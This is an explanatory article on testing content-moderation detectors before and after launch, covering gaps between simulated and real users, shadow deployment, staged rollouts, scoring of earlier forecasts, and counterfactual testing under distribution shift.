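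The gap between simulated and real results also differs between groups of users. Seshadri and colleagues compared success rates with real and simulated users at each level of difficulty. The average difference was 11.7 points for white speakers of standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing whether a system stays within a limit on wrongful flags for each dialect therefore requires posts by people who speak it.

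None of these people were trying to get a forbidden post past a moderator, so their gaps can't be used to correct the behaviour of simulated drug sellers. But the gaps make it unsafe to assume that a fluent simulated seller gives up, persists or rewords as a real one would.

### Limits that better engineering does not remove

OpenAI could repair its test pipeline. Some other causes of error would remain even in a perfect simulator.

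A tester can't inject a change that nobody has thought of. After launch, reviewers can find such a change by checking a random sample of posts for violations that fit none of the changes in the test specification. Williams and colleagues formalised this check by searching real conversations for misbehaviour missing from their list of 20. The check needs large samples. If a new kind of violation makes up one in 10,000 posts and reviewers read 5,000, they have a 61 percent chance of seeing none. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, even with hundreds of thousands of conversations.

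Users may also respond to the launched system itself, in ways that don't appear in any earlier data. The sign of this is that recall is good for the first few days, then falls only where the new system is removing posts. If recall falls just as much where the old system is still in use, the cause is more likely a change that affects everybody, such as a news event.

A team that improves its detector against the same simulated users for months will also make it good at catching those users in particular. The score in the simulator then rises with every version while the score on recent real posts stays flat. A result that depends on which model plays the users is another warning sign. When Seshadri and colleagues switched the simulated user from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 and kept the agent the same, the agent's success rate rose from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. Zhou and colleagues recommend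 using separate sets of human conversations to improve a simulator and to evaluate it. They add that agreement between several simulators makes a result more credible but can't replace testing with real people.

### Silent running on live traffic

Before launch, the new detector can score every live post while only the old system's decisions take effect. This is often called shadow deployment. It removes the problem of outdated inputs and most of the problem of an unrealistic environment, but it requires running two systems at once.

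Reviewers can compare two systems with less work by reading only the posts on which the systems disagree. In a hypothetical example, the systems score a million posts, and reviewers check a random 500 from each group of disagreements.

| | Posts | Share that break the rules | Violations | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old system flags | 2,000 | 40% | 800 | 1,200 |
| Only the new system flags | 3,000 | 60% | 1,800 | 1,200 |

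The new system catches 1,000 more violations, give or take about 155, with roughly the same number of wrongful flags. If 2.7 percent of the posts break the rules, that is a gain of 3.7 percentage points in recall for 1,000 reviews. The comparison doesn't count violations that both systems miss, so the team still needs a random sample to estimate either system's recall.

Running the new detector on users' posts without acting on the results can't show how users will react to removals. Within a week of the first removals, users may stop using a code word that the detector recognises.

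### Staged release

In a staged release, the new system acts on a small share of the traffic first, perhaps 1 percent, and then on 5, 25 and 100 percent. Engineers call the first stage a canary release. The team compares the traffic under the new system with the rest of the platform over the same days, so a holiday or an election affects both groups. Before the first stage, the team should set the conditions for continuing and for rolling back, just as it sets a pass mark before a test.

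Dividing the platform by community or region is usually better than dividing it by individual post. If the new system handles a random 1 percent of posts, a seller loses an occasional advertisement and learns almost nothing. If it handles everything in one city, sellers there have a reason to change their wording, and the team can see how long that takes. Sellers may also move to the next city, which would make the new system look better than it is. Small rollout stages also contain few rare violations. On a platform with 10 million posts a day, 1 percent of the traffic contains about 2,700 violations a day. If a twentieth of those are drug sales, the team sees only 135 of them a day.

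A stage should last longer than the label delay plus the time users need to react. If labels take three weeks, a decision made after five days is based almost entirely on how many posts the system flags.

### Scoring earlier forecasts

The team can treat each test result as a dated forecast and score it after launch. Williams and colleagues measure the error as a factor,

max(forecast / real, real / forecast),

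so that a forecast twice too high and one twice too low count the same. If a test predicted recovery in 14 days and it took 21, the error is 1.5. The team should also calculate the error of "same as last time", since OpenAI's simulation looked much stronger before that comparison than after it.

Many forecasts about adaptation are conditional, so a team can score them only once the event they depend on occurs. For example, a team may predict that recall will return to 75 percent within two weeks of a new code word appearing, and then no new code word appears for a year. The team's record of scored forecasts will therefore grow slowly. That record should include the forecasts that turned out badly and any corrections made after the team saw the outcome. Williams and colleagues found and corrected two errors in their inputs at that point, and each correction made their method look worse.

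After enough launches, a team can judge how much to trust the next simulated result by how far off its past forecasts were. If half of them were off by more than a factor of 1.5 and the team predicts recovery in 14 days, the actual recovery time has about an even chance of falling outside 9 to 21 days.

### Testing a shift that has already appeared

When monitoring detects a change after launch, the labels needed to measure its effect may not arrive for weeks. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose reproducing the observed change in older data that is already labelled. Their models use tabular data and are not content detectors.

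Different causes can be hard to tell apart because they change the data in similar ways. In one example, a music service predicts which customers will leave, and its data suddenly show less listening. Customers may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or a fault in the data pipeline may be filling in zeros for people who listen as much as ever.

The method reproduces a change in customers by giving more weight to the old records that resemble current ones. It reproduces a fault separately, by damaging the old records in the same way, for example by deleting the same fields at the same rate. It then runs the model on the altered records and scores its predictions against the known labels.

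In a hypothetical moderation example, 10 percent of permitted posts in the labelled data are voice notes. The system wrongly flags 4 percent of those and 1 percent of other permitted posts, or 1.3 percent overall. Voice notes now make up 30 percent of permitted posts, so reweighting gives an expected false positive rate of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4, or 1.9 percent. Engineers also discover that a fault is cutting half of the transcripts short. They shorten half of the labelled transcripts in the same way, which raises the false positive rate on voice notes to 6 percent. The overall estimate is then 2.5 percent, and repairing the fault should bring it down to 1.9 percent.

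Leest and colleagues added simulated faults to real datasets and compared the estimated scores with the true ones. When fields were missing from the music service's data, assuming that nothing had changed gave an average error of 11.2 points of F1. Standard reweighting alone gave 9.9, and the combined method, which reproduced both causes, gave 6.8. The combined method was best in most comparisons but not all. In the main experiments, the researchers assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault, which is optimistic.

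In a twelve-week example with labels that arrived 37 days late, the method helped to decide which faults to repair. In week 6, a fault affected many customers' profiles, but fixing it would have gained little, and a less conspicuous fault in the payment data was doing more damage. In week 8, the method did not detect a sharp drop in the model's performance. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled since the week before, for reasons the researchers could not establish. Reweighting assumes that customers who look alike in the data still behave alike. In moderation, it would assume that similar posts still deserve the same label. It will therefore not detect a concept shift, and it cannot account for a new code word that appears in none of the old posts, because there are no examples to reweight.
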